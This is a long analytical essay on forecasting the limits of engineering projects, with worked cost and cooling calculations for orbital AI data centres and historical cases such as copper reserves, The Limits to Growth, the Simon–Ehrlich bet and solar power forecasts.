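McCray's *California Dreamin'* describes how Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, began designing self-contained space colonies with his students in 1969, with calculations of their structure, energy supply and ecology. He estimated that the first would cost about $30 billion, compared with about $25 billion for the Apollo programme. By 1980, dozens of groups promoting space had about 40,000 members in total, but nobody has built a colony.

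O'Neill's cost estimate relied on NASA's projections for the space shuttle. NASA had planned about 50 flights a year but never flew more than nine. The shortfall made his estimate far too optimistic, but it did not show that a colony would fall apart or run out of air. A fair record of exploratory engineering would therefore list every detailed design, whether or not anyone built it, and assess the physics, the cost and the date separately.

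It is hard to judge the physics of a design that needs tools that do not exist, because its supporters can always say that the tools will come later. They can make the claim easier to test by naming an early experiment that could count against it. The National Research Council compared Drexler's work with studies of space elevators, which would need a cable made of a hypothetical carbon nanotube composite. A supporter of the elevator could state the strength the cable needs, plus a margin, and the length of sample needed for a fair test. For molecular manufacturing, a good early test would be to build the same small three-dimensional structure many times and count the misplaced atoms.

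## Finding the limit that binds: data centres in orbit

A design can obey every law of physics and still be too heavy, too expensive or too slow to build. Forecasting how far it will spread requires finding the binding constraint, which is the limit the project reaches first. Relaxing any other limit changes little. If a bakery's mixers can make dough for 800 loaves an hour and its ovens can bake 500, buying more mixers does not increase output. If the bakery doubles its ovens, the mixers become the binding constraint.

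The forecaster puts every limit into the same unit, finds the tightest one, relaxes it and repeats the comparison. This works for limits on quantity, where only the smallest counts. Costs add up, so for those the forecaster uses a sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time to see which changes the total most. Proposals to put AI data centres in orbit need both checks.

### The hope and the objection

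According to Scientific American, most of the proposals use an orbit along the boundary between day and night, where a satellite is almost always in sunlight. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by Forethought, a research group concerned with the effects of advanced AI, assumes that panels there work 95 per cent of the time, in sunlight of 1,361 watts per square metre. On the ground, full sun delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, and a panel at a good site averages 28 to 32 per cent of its full output. A panel in orbit therefore collects 4.0 to 4.6 times as much energy as one of the same size on the ground.

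Satellites also avoid the wait for a grid connection, which can take years. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), an assessment from the University of Virginia, treats orbital data centres as a possible strategic alternative to building on the ground. In early 2026, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX builds both rockets and AI models, said that "the lowest-cost place to put AI will be space" within two years, or maybe three.

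Computers can be cooled in a vacuum, contrary to the usual objection to data centres in orbit. There is no air to carry heat away, but every warm surface also loses heat by radiating infrared light, and this works best in a vacuum. A vacuum flask keeps coffee hot partly because its silvered walls radiate very little. A satellite can use a surface that radiates well, so the useful question is how large that surface has to be.

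### Cooling one megawatt

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that each square metre of a surface radiates:

P/A = εσT⁴

Here ε is the emissivity, the fraction of a perfect radiator's output that the surface emits at the same temperature, σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K (27°C) and an emissivity of 0.9, one face radiates 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴, or 413 watts per square metre. A flat panel has two faces, so each square metre of panel radiates about 830 watts. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so one megawatt of computing needs about 1,200 square metres of panel in the ideal case, or a square about 35 metres on a side.

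Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, starts from different premises in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) and gets 2,500 square metres. Applying these premises one at a time shows how each affects the figure.

| Premise | Area for 1 MW of computing (m²) |
|---|---:|
| 300 K, two faces, nothing else in view | 1,210 |
| Radiator at 350 K instead | 650 |
| Only one face counted | 1,310 |
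| 15 per cent of the view lost | 1,540 |
| 25 per cent more heat, from pumps, power conversion and other equipment | 1,920 |
| 150 W/m² absorbed from the surroundings, including the Sun and the Earth | 2,500 |

Temperature matters most because radiated heat rises with its fourth power. The estimate of 2,500 square metres assumes that the radiator is at 350 K (77°C) and that only one face radiates. Forethought says modern chips start to slow down at 83 to 85°C, and it expects the coolant to reach only 40 to 60°C. At 40°C, Turyshev's formula gives 4,700 square metres of radiating surface, or 2,350 square metres of panel if both faces radiate equally well. The estimate of 2,500 is therefore reasonable, because the effects of its two assumptions roughly cancel out.

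Forethought calculates that a two-sided panel at 20°C would shed 633 watts per square metre, net of the heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. Forethought mistakenly applies white paint's 9 per cent absorption of sunlight to the Earth's infrared as well, but a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. Correcting this lowers the result to about 585 watts. However, Forethought also assumes constant full sunlight on one face, and an operator could avoid most of that by turning the panel edge-on to the Sun.

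In Turyshev's satellite, the solar panels are larger than the radiators because each square metre of panel yields about 300 watts, while each square metre of radiator sheds about 500. The satellite needs 5,640 square metres of panels for each megawatt of computing. Anyone who accepts that a satellite could carry enough solar panels to run the computers should also accept that it could carry enough radiators to cool them. The total area is still a problem, because all of it has to be launched and survive hits from small pieces of debris.

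### From square metres to dollars

Turyshev's solar arrays weigh 16.9 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, and the radiators weigh 12.5. He leaves out batteries because the orbit has so little darkness. The structure, engines, communications equipment, shielding and computer packaging add another 5 to 30 kilograms, for a total of 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt.

He then compares this with a data centre on the ground, where the buildings, cooling and electrical equipment cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, not counting the chips. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the orbital version matches that only if the spacecraft costs at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch. SpaceX's list price for its Falcon 9 rocket is $74 million for up to 22,000 kilograms. That is about $3,360 per kilogram for the launch alone, or 3.4 to 13.5 times the limit for building and launch combined. Every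 extra $1,000 per kilowatt for ground links or operations lowers that limit by $25 per kilogram.

The allowance depends on what the comparison includes. Turyshev's ground figure leaves out electricity, which would cost about $3,500 per kilowatt over five years at $80 per megawatt-hour. It also compares the full price of a building that may last 20 years with a satellite that may last five. Counting a quarter of the building's cost and adding the electricity gives a five-year ground cost of $6,000 to $13,500 per kilowatt, ignoring interest. The allowance then falls to between $150 and $340 per kilogram.

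### Forethought's six scenarios

Forethought compared the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years in three scenarios on the ground and three in orbit. It assumed $25.6 billion of computer hardware in each, so subtracting that amount leaves the cost of everything else.

| Scenario | Total ($bn) | Without computers ($bn) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ground, connected to the grid | 37.6 | 12.0 |
| Ground, off the grid, solar and batteries | 42.5 | 16.9 |
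| Ground, off the grid, solar with gas backup | 36.8 | 11.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | 48.2 | 22.6 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg, lighter equipment | 35.0 | 9.4 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg, much lighter equipment | 30.3 | 4.7 |

Data centres in orbit become competitive when launch costs about $100 per kilogram. Forethought puts today's cost at $1,500. The table also shows that they could save at most 30 per cent over the cheapest ground scenario. If solar power, cooling, satellites and launches were all free, the total would be $25.6 billion, compared with $36.8 billion on the ground.

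Counting only the power supply, orbit breaks even at a higher launch cost. Forethought's ordinary orbital array costs $1,198 and weighs 17.56 kilograms per kilowatt of continuous power, while a ground system with solar panels and gas backup costs $5,590. The two cost the same when launch costs (5,590 − 1,198) ÷ 17.56, or $250 per kilogram. If the ground system uses batteries instead of gas, it costs $20,307 and the array breaks even at almost $1,100 per kilogram. A supporter of orbital computing can therefore quote a launch-cost target that is much easier to meet by ruling out gas on the ground, or by leaving out the weight of the computers and radiators.

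The hoped-for launch costs depend on reusing Starship, the large rocket SpaceX is developing. Forethought assumes that the first stage, or booster, costs $60 million and the upper stage, or ship, costs $30 million. If each booster flies ten times and each ship only once, a flight costs $6 million for the booster, $30 million for the ship and $5 million for operations. That totals $41 million, or $228 per kilogram for a payload of 180 tonnes. If the ship also flies ten times, its share falls to $3 million and the total to $14 million. The payload falls to 150 tonnes because the ship must carry landing fuel, so the cost is $93 per kilogram. If both stages fly 25 times and operations are cheaper, the cost falls to $51 per kilogram.

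Forethought thinks cooling is manageable. It expects new carbon-fibre radiators to shed 175 to 360 watts of heat per kilogram, including their plumbing, compared with about 13 for those on the International Space Station. In its middle scenario, radiators make up only about 2 per cent of the total cost. Nobody has flown radiators like these at close to the required size, although NASA has tested carbon-composite panels on the ground.

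A broken chip costs more in orbit than on the ground, where a technician can replace it. In orbit, its share of the solar panels, radiators and launch cost goes to waste. Meta's experience with a cluster of 16,384 chips suggests that about 9 per cent fail each year. At that rate, 62 per cent (0.91⁵) would still work after five years, so Forethought adds the 38 per cent that had failed to the cost of everything except the chips. The right addition depends on what the operator wants. Matching the total computing of a fully working system over five years would take about 25 per cent more equipment, while having full capacity on the last day would take 60 per cent more.

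Repair might not be cheaper. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) adds robots, spare parts and replaceable modules to the design, which raises the weight to 50 to 75 kilograms per kilowatt. The extra 16 kilograms are about what Forethought's 38 per cent would add to a 40-kilogram satellite. The robots would perform about 400 operations per megawatt each year, mostly planned upgrades, and need 5 to 9 tonnes of supplies. They could make the equipment last longer, but the consultancy BCG expects maintenance in orbit to take more than ten years to mature.

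### Where the estimates disagree

Forethought's $100 per kilogram covers the launch alone, while Turyshev's $250 to $1,000 also has to cover the spacecraft. The lower figure therefore does not show that Forethought is more demanding.

Forethought and Turyshev broadly agree on weight. In Forethought's slow scenario, 1,095 launches put about 4 gigawatts into orbit. At 150 tonnes per launch, this is 41 kilograms per kilowatt, well within Turyshev's range. Their estimates of radiator weight differ by a factor of two to four, but radiators make up less than a third of the total.

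The large difference is in the cost of building a satellite. In Forethought's middle scenario, everything but the computers costs $9,400 per kilowatt, or $6,800 without the allowance for failures. Launching 35 to 41 kilograms at $100 per kilogram takes $3,500 to $4,100 of the $6,800. That leaves $2,700 to $3,300 to build the whole spacecraft, or roughly $65 to $95 per kilogram, counting the weight of the computers but not their price. Turyshev asks only what the total would have to be, without choosing a figure for building costs.

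The aerospace engineer Andrew McCalip is more sceptical. In early 2026 his online calculator put the cost of a one-gigawatt orbital data centre at about $42 billion, nearly three times that of one on the ground. His ground figure is too low to include the chips, so the figure to compare with his $42 billion is Forethought's $9.4 billion. McCalip told TechCrunch that people take cheap Starship launches for granted and forget that satellites cost almost $1,000 per kilogram. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the satellites alone would cost almost $40 billion per gigawatt.

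Neither building cost is well established. Much of an orbital data centre would be solar panels and radiators, which should be cheaper per kilogram than the antennas and radios that fill today's communications satellites. Forethought estimates $68 per kilogram for its ordinary solar array. But a whole spacecraft also needs engines, pumps, laser links and testing, and nobody has mass-produced one of this kind.

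SpaceX's licence application assumed 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which is lighter than either Turyshev's or Forethought's estimates. Turyshev's solar arrays and radiators weigh 22.8 kilograms per kilowatt even with no losses and no heat from the surroundings. Forethought's lightest array and best radiators weigh 11.2 kilograms per kilowatt, not counting the computers.

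### Changing one input at a time

In a simple model, the five-year cost per kilowatt, excluding the computers, is the weight per kilowatt multiplied by the combined cost of building and launching each kilogram, plus 38 per cent for failures. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, with launch and the spacecraft each costing $100 per kilogram, the result is 40 × $200 × 1.38, or about $11,000. Forethought's ground scenarios range from $11,200 to $16,900.

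| Input changed | New value | Cost per kW ($) |
|---|---|---:|
| None | | 11,000 |
| Launch cost | $228 per kg, ship used once | 18,100 |
| Launch cost | $1,500 per kg | 88,300 |
| Spacecraft cost | $1,000 per kg | 60,700 |
| Total weight | 34 kg per kW | 9,400 |
| Total weight | 59 kg per kW | 16,300 |
| Radiator area | 1,200 m² per MW | 9,200 |
| Radiator area | 4,700 m² per MW | 14,100 |
| Chip failures | none | 8,000 |
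| Chip failures | 20 per cent a year | 13,400 |

Launch cost and spacecraft cost can each change which option is cheaper, and by a wide margin. To match the grid-connected data centre at $12,000 per kilowatt, their sum must be below about $217 per kilogram. If spacecraft cost $1,000 per kilogram, orbit would cost $55,200 per kilowatt even with free launches. Cheap launches are therefore necessary but not enough, and once SpaceX achieves them, the cost of building satellites may become the main obstacle.

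The radiator area hardly matters by comparison. Going from the ideal 1,200 square metres to the pessimistic 4,700 adds about $4,900 per kilowatt, which could decide a close comparison but could not change the result at today's launch cost. This holds only if engineers can build light radiators. The space station's radiators run at about −40°C. At 20°C the same design would shed about 2.5 times as much heat, or 33 watts per kilogram, and using it would raise the weight to about 66 kilograms per kilowatt and the cost to $18,200.

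The model leaves out the loss of working chips when a whole satellite fails. The chips cost $25,600 per kilowatt, more than twice as much as everything else in the starting case. If 2 per cent of satellites failed each year, the operator would lose about 5 per cent of its computing over five years, worth roughly $1,300 per kilowatt. Radiation looks like a smaller problem. Google found no permanent faults in its own AI chip at 20 times the dose expected over five years, although the memory began to malfunction at 2.7 times the expected dose.

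Some kinds of computing run into a limit on data transfer first. Turyshev calculates that a one-megawatt satellite with a single 200-gigabit laser could exchange about 26 gigabits per second with the ground, after allowing for clouds and the time it spends out of sight. A chatbot would need far less, since even ten million tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per second, at four bytes each, come to only 0.3 gigabits per second. Training a large model is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly, and today's links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second. Those links could be the binding constraint on training even if launches were cheap.

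### How many gigawatts could go up each year

Musk's claim is about cost, but a forecast of how much computing will be in orbit must also account for limits on quantity. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, one gigawatt of data centres weighs 40,000 tonnes and takes 267 Starship launches of 150 tonnes each. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026), a sceptical briefing on SpaceX's plans, reports that US regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year. If all of them carried data centres, they would add 0.54 gigawatts a year.

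If companies add 25 gigawatts of AI computing a year, putting a tenth of it in orbit would take about 670 launches a year, more than four times the approved number. SpaceX's goal is 100 gigawatts a year, which it says would take thousands of launches. With 150 tonnes per launch, it would take about 6,700 launches a year at 10 kilograms per kilowatt, and nearly 27,000, or 73 a day, at 40 kilograms per kilowatt.

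Starship had reached orbit only twice by the beginning of December 2026, so the approvals are not yet the binding constraint. Twenty-five flights in a year, all carrying data centres, would add less than 0.1 gigawatts. As SpaceX flies more often, it will run into the limit on approved launches, which regulators can raise. Forethought thinks the supply of chips may eventually matter more than the supply of rockets. In that case, moving data centres into orbit would change where the chips run but not how many there are.

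Canales concludes that launch capacity, cooling and chip life point to a pilot fleet at most. His figures are worth checking because he used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned regulators in the case. The launch figures hold up, since Forethought also gives the limit of 145 and a result of about 0.5 gigawatts a year. His doubts about cooling are harder to reconcile with the radiator calculation, unless the radiators turn out to be as heavy as the space station's.

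### What had changed by December 2026

On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed SpaceX to operate up to a million data-centre satellites, a project it calls Starmind. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that SpaceX must put the first satellite in orbit by November 2033 and complete the system by November 2040. The licence removes a legal obstacle that would eventually have stopped the project, but it does not make launches cheaper or allow more of them. It is also weak evidence of what SpaceX will build, because the company did not have to post a bond and can meet the 2033 deadline with one satellite. Collisions could still lead to tighter rules. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that the Secure World Foundation is concerned about collisions and the American Astronomical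 Society about the effects on astronomy.

Nvidia's new space computer, Kyber Galaxy, changes a constraint, but not the binding one. It has 72 of the graphics processors that do most AI work, and *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that SpaceX will build it into the Starmind satellites. It is a third of the size and weight of the ground version, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). This saving is larger than the 54 per cent in Forethought's most favourable scenario. If the ground version weighs 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the saving is 6.7 kilograms, worth about $1,800 per kilowatt in the simple model. At today's launch cost it would be worth much more, but orbit would still be far too expensive. *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a launch in 2027, which is still only a plan.

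Google's Project Suncatcher also shows an intent to test data centres in orbit. In November 2025, Google announced that it would launch two prototype satellites with the imaging company Planet by early 2027. Launching two satellites does not make later ones cheaper, but the results could improve the estimates. Google eventually wants to fly satellites close together and connect them at 1 to 2 terabits per second, which could ease the limit on training. In its own study, Google expected launch prices to fall below $200 per kilogram only by the mid-2030s, several years after Musk's date.

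Starship's recent flights are the most relevant news because they bear on launch cost. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released working communications satellites there (Wall, 2026, *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*). After the next flight, SpaceX caught the returning ship at its launch site on 14 November (Jewett, 2026, *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time*). It had also planned to catch the booster, but called off the attempt over safety concerns and brought the booster down offshore (Cosmic Log, 2026, *Starship soars, but SpaceX misses out on booster catch*).

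SpaceX must catch the ship to get from $228 per kilogram to $93, but the lower figure also assumes that each ship flies ten times with little repair between flights. No ship had yet gone to orbit twice. SpaceX has no public list price for Starship, and customers may pay far more than a flight costs the company. For its own satellites, SpaceX needs only a lower cost, but Google and other customers also need a lower price.

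## Telling fixed limits from limits that move

Launch cost largely determines whether data centres in orbit can be profitable, and it has fallen before and may fall again. The most heat a surface can radiate at a given temperature, however, will never change. The two limits look alike in a calculation because each is a number the design must work within. Forecasters tend to be too pessimistic when they mistake an engineering or economic limit for a law of nature, and too optimistic when they assume that every limit can eventually be overcome.

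A forecaster can distinguish fixed limits from limits that move by asking what would have to change for a limit to move, and whether it has moved before. If only a different law of nature would move it, the limit is fixed for any device that meets the assumptions behind it. If a better alloy, a cheaper factory or a new regulation could move it, its history gives some idea of how fast.

A forecast based only on past progress can miss a limit. In 1985 Intel's newest processor for personal computers ran at 16 megahertz. By 2004 its fastest ran at 3,800, and Intel had expected the same design to reach 10,000. Twenty years later its fastest processor ran at about 6,200. Engineers had kept the heat manageable by lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, but at around one volt the transistors began to leak too much current. Forecasters extrapolating from the record up to 2004 would have expected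 speeds to keep rising, unless they also asked what that required and found that the voltage had to keep falling but no longer could.

### Reserves and the contents of the crust

A mineral reserve is the part of known deposits that companies could mine at a profit with today's prices and methods. Resources also include deposits that are too poor or too remote to mine profitably now, and often an estimate of undiscovered ones. The Earth's crust contains far more than either, and that total is a physical limit. The size of the reserves is an economic limit, which changes with prices, mining methods and knowledge of the deposits.

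*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of the world economy, put copper reserves at 308 million tons, enough for 36 years at the rate of use at the time. Miners have since extracted more than twice that amount, yet reserves in the mid-2020s were about 980 million tonnes, or 43 years' supply at 23 million tonnes a year. Reserves grew because companies found new deposits and learned to mine poorer ones profitably. Around 1900 few mines extracted ore containing less than 2 per cent copper, and many now extract ore with about 0.5 per cent. Dividing reserves by yearly use therefore shows how many years of supply companies have proven, and they have little reason to pay for exploring much further ahead.

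The crust figure can mislead in the other direction. Average continental rock contains about 28 grams of copper per tonne, so the top kilometre holds some 11 trillion tonnes, enough for almost half a million years. But a miner would have to process about 36,000 tonnes of ordinary rock to get one tonne of copper, compared with 200 tonnes of today's poorer ores. Energy and cost would stop the mining long before the copper ran out. Smil, in *Décarbonner*, likewise expects enormous quantities of fossil fuels to stay in the ground because they cost too much to extract.

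### How World3 works

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote *The Limits to Growth* for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people. The team used a computer model called World3, which simulates the world from 1900 to 2100. Its five linked parts are population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023, *Recalibration of limits to growth*).

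Two feedback loops make the simulated world grow exponentially. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later, and more factories make more equipment for building factories. The model limits this growth by setting a maximum area of farmland and drawing all metals and fuels from a single fixed stock of resources.

Growth can stop before this stock runs out. In the 1972 version, obtaining resources takes 10 per cent of industrial capital when half the stock is left, 50 per cent when 30 per cent is left and 70 per cent when 20 per cent is left. As less capital remains for everything else, new investment eventually fails to replace worn-out factories. Industrial output then drops, farms get less machinery and fertiliser, and food shortages raise the death rate.

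The book presented 12 scenarios. In the standard run, which continues the trends of the time, resource depletion causes a collapse. In another scenario, which doubles the resources, pollution causes the collapse instead. Doubling a stock adds little time when use grows exponentially. A stock that would last 250 years at a constant rate of use lasts about 60 if use grows by 4 per cent a year, and twice that stock lasts about 76. With very broad use of new technology, the decline comes only near 2100. Population and industry level off without a collapse only in the scenario where people deliberately stabilise both.

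### What the scenarios predicted

The team said its scenarios were not predictions. But according to Herrington's summary in *Update to limits to growth*, it concluded from them that food production, industrial output and finally population would decline within this century if the world kept pursuing economic growth.

A table in *The Limits to Growth* showed that the copper reserves of 1972 would last 21 years if use kept growing at 4.6 per cent a year and nobody found any more. Some critics say the book therefore predicted that copper would run out by 1993. But the same table gave 48 years for five times the reserves, and the book's model, World3, assumed a much larger stock. The critics made the same mistake they accused the book of making when they read a figure for reserves as a date of exhaustion.

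Several researchers have compared the scenarios with later data. Graham Turner found in 2008 and again in 2012 that the standard run fitted best. Herrington, using a newer version of the model, found in 2021 that the doubled-resources and technology scenarios were closest. Nebel and colleagues adjusted 35 of the model's parameters to match eight sets of data, most covering the past 50 years, and reduced the overall error by 18 per cent compared with the standard run. The adjusted model starts with 30 per cent more resources and its pollution peaks about 50 years later, but it still collapses from lack of resources between 2024 and 2030.

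This is weak evidence of a coming collapse. The data cover years of growth, when most of the scenarios rise together, so a good fit is little help in predicting when the curves will turn down. The standard run and the scenario with twice the resources had almost the same error, 0.332 and 0.347. Nebel and colleagues also had no direct measure of resources or pollution, the two possible causes of collapse, so they used fossil fuel consumption and carbon dioxide levels instead. One of their fitted values puts 102 per cent of working-age people in the labour force, which suggests that the fitting procedure was compensating for errors elsewhere in the model. They warn against relying on the timing of the peak.

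They also point out that the United Nations' Human Development Index began to fall in 2019. The pandemic is a simpler explanation, and by 2023 the index had reached a new high. World energy use was still rising in 2025, although the predicted period of collapse has a few years left.

The resource limit in World3 is mostly economic, since it depends on how steeply extraction costs rise as the stock shrinks. Better mining, recycling and substitutes can all slow that rise, and for copper they have. It is harder to dismiss the argument in *The Limits to Growth* that exponential growth soon uses up the room gained by relaxing any one limit.

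### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would keep overcoming shortages. He publicly offered to bet $10,000 that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run. In 1980, Paul Ehrlich, a biologist whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* had warned of mass famine, accepted the bet with John Harte and John Holdren. Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, later recounted that Simon let them choose any resource and any future date.

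They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and worked out how much of each metal $200 would buy in September 1980. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in September 1990, after allowing for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less. Simon took the larger risk, because a price can rise by more than 100 per cent but can't fall by more than that.

The world's population grew by 850 million during the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) reports that the prices of tin and tungsten fell by more than 60 per cent and copper by about 20 per cent, while nickel and chromium became only slightly cheaper. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

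The $576 payment was in 1990 dollars. Consumer prices had risen by 58 per cent, so the metals would have had to cost about $1,580 in 1990 to keep their real value. The payment implies that they cost about $1,004, a real fall of 36 per cent, which is the figure that Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* gives. People who compare $576 with the original $1,000 mistakenly get a fall of 58 per cent.

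Simon was also lucky with the dates of the bet. Metals were expensive in 1980 after a decade of inflation and oil shocks. A deep recession followed, and in 1985 an international agreement propping up the price of tin collapsed. According to Our World in Data, nickel and chromium would have been more expensive than at the start if the bet had ended in 1989.

| Version of the bet | Result |
|---|---|
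| All 98 ten-year periods, 1900–2007 | Ehrlich wins 61% |
| All 83 twenty-five-year periods, 1900–2007 | Ehrlich wins 59% |
| Each metal separately, each decade since 1900 | About even |
| 1980 to 2024, without tungsten | Copper and chromium dearer, nickel and tin cheaper |

*Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) is the source of the ten-year and twenty-five-year results. It found that 1980 to 1990 was among the 15 worst of the 98 decades for Ehrlich, and that he would have made 10.5 per cent on average. An earlier study by McClintick and Emmett looked at only ten separate decades and found that Simon would have won five of them by large margins.

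The 98 periods are weaker evidence than they seem, because most overlap and the data contain only about ten separate decades. The terms of the bet also favour Ehrlich when prices are erratic. Suppose $200 is spent on each of two metals, then one doubles in price and the other halves. The metals are now worth $500 in total, so Ehrlich wins, although a doubling followed by a halving would return a single price to its starting point. This may be partly why Ehrlich does better in the study by Kiel and colleagues than when Our World in Data scores each metal separately.

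Results over longer periods also depend on the dates chosen. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, finds that only copper and nickel were cheaper in 2024 than in 1900. Our World in Data concludes that the prices of all five metals have fluctuated around much the same level for more than a century, while yearly production of copper has grown 40-fold and of nickel 250-fold. This supports Simon more than Ehrlich, for a reason the 1990 settlement could not have shown. Miners have moved the economic limit about as fast as demand has grown, though nothing guarantees that they can keep doing so.

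### Forecasts of solar power

Forecasters of solar power have often treated a moving limit as if it were nearly fixed. In 2009 the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected the world to have 244 gigawatts of solar panels by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016. By the end of 2025 it had about 2,800 gigawatts, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026).

Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland studied every edition of the IEA's yearly *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022. They report in pv magazine that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but its solar projections were repeatedly far too low.

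| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast (GW) | Outcome |
|---|---|---:|---|
| IEA, 2009 | Total capacity in 2030 | 244 | Passed in 2016; about 2,800 by end of 2025 |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | Highest yearly additions to 2024 | 125 | 593 in 2024 |
| IEA net-zero scenario, 2022 | Highest yearly additions, in 2040 | 657 | 605–690 in 2025 |
| IEA current policies, 2025 | Average yearly additions to 2035 | 540 | 605–690 in 2025; 547 expected in 2026 |
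| BloombergNEF, August 2026 | Additions in 2026 | 649 | 556 expected by November |

The range for 2025 comes from different ways of counting. The IEA first reported 605 gigawatts and later 634, while IEA PVPS's *Trends in PV Applications 2026* (2026) gives about 690.

Many of the IEA's figures are scenarios rather than forecasts, which limits what their errors prove. Its current policies scenario includes only measures already in force, so it can turn out too low because governments adopt new ones. The net-zero scenario, by contrast, is built to meet a climate target. Yet even in that scenario, annual installations peak at 657 gigawatts, and actual installations were already close to that level 15 years before the projected peak.

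Commercial forecasters did no better, so an official agency's caution can't fully explain the error. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly solar installations to level off at 120 to 125 gigawatts. The research firm BloombergNEF forecast 124 to 157 gigawatts for 2021, and later raised its range to between 160 and 209.

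In 2026, by contrast, solar forecasts were too high. The IEA expects solar additions to fall by 14 per cent, the first fall in more than a decade (Øvrebø, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, 2026). BloombergNEF cut its forecast for the year by 93 gigawatts between August and the end of November. Most of the cut was in China, where developers now have to sell power in competitive auctions instead of receiving fixed payments (Joule Post, *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters*, 2026). Several large markets also have more solar power at midday than they can use, so operators have to switch panels off.

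The IEA had given a similar reason for its projection of 540 gigawatts a year. pv magazine describes it as the growing difficulty of fitting solar power into the grid. This limit can move if people build more storage and power lines, or use more electricity at midday. The world added almost 110 gigawatts of battery storage in 2025, about 40 per cent more than the year before. The IEA and BloombergNEF both expect solar installations to rise again from 2027, but only to 632 and 658 gigawatts respectively in 2030. Lopez and his colleagues had thought the market could reach 1,000 gigawatts a year by then.

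### The learning rate

Solar power spread faster than forecasters expected partly because it became so cheap. A learning rate is the percentage by which the cost of one unit falls each time cumulative production doubles. If the rate is L, the cost after production has grown from Q₀ to Q is:

C = C₀ × (1 − L)^(log₂(Q/Q₀))

At a learning rate of 20 per cent, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20 per cent. Ten times the production is 3.32 doublings, which leaves 0.8^3.32, or 48 per cent, of the original cost. A hundred times the production would leave 23 per cent.

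Solar panels have had a learning rate of roughly 20 per cent over several decades, but complete solar farms have recently had a higher one. *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026) gives figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency, which counted 2,393 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025. The world had about 40 gigawatts in 2010, so capacity grew 60-fold, or 5.9 doublings. If costs had fallen by 20 per cent with each doubling, the total fall would have been 73 per cent. Installation costs actually fell by 88 per cent, which implies a learning rate of about 30 per cent.

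As with the metals wager, the starting date matters. A shortage of silicon kept panels expensive until shortly before 2010, so starting just after the shortage makes the decline look steeper than the long-run trend. The calculation also attributes the whole fall to production, although cheaper materials and larger factories contributed, and low prices led people to buy more panels.

A learning rate is the percentage fall in cost each time total installed capacity doubles, and doublings take longer as the total grows. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, reports that the IEA expects the world to install another 3,600 gigawatts of solar from 2026 to 2031. That would raise the total from 2,800 to 6,400 gigawatts, or 1.2 doublings. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, costs would fall by 23 per cent in six years.

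The formula has no lower limit, but the cost of a solar farm does, because it needs glass, metal, land and labour, whose costs may not fall at all. More efficient cells need less of everything for the same output, but the Shockley–Queisser limit leaves ordinary silicon cells little room to improve. Cheaper equipment may not make the electricity cheaper, either. IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs 2025* puts the average cost of solar electricity at $44 per megawatt-hour, the same as in 2024, because more expensive finance and slightly lower output per panel cancelled out the savings on equipment.

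### Smil's case for slow transitions

Vaclav Smil, the subject of *Science* magazine's profile *The realist* (2018), supports replacing fossil fuels but thinks the world is very unlikely to do it by 2050, because of the amount of fuel and equipment involved. In the 19th century, coal and then oil had to replace about 1.5 billion tonnes of wood a year. In 2022 the world produced 15.5 billion tonnes of coal, oil and gas.

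People would also have to replace the machines that burn these fuels. Smil counts more than 4,000 gigawatts of coal and gas power stations, nearly 1.5 billion engines in vehicles, over half a billion gas boilers, almost 120,000 merchant ships and about 25,000 airliners. Many of these machines last for decades. Electric cars made up a quarter of new car sales in 2025, or about 20 million cars. At that rate, replacing 1.5 billion engines would take 75 years, or about 19 years if every new car were electric.

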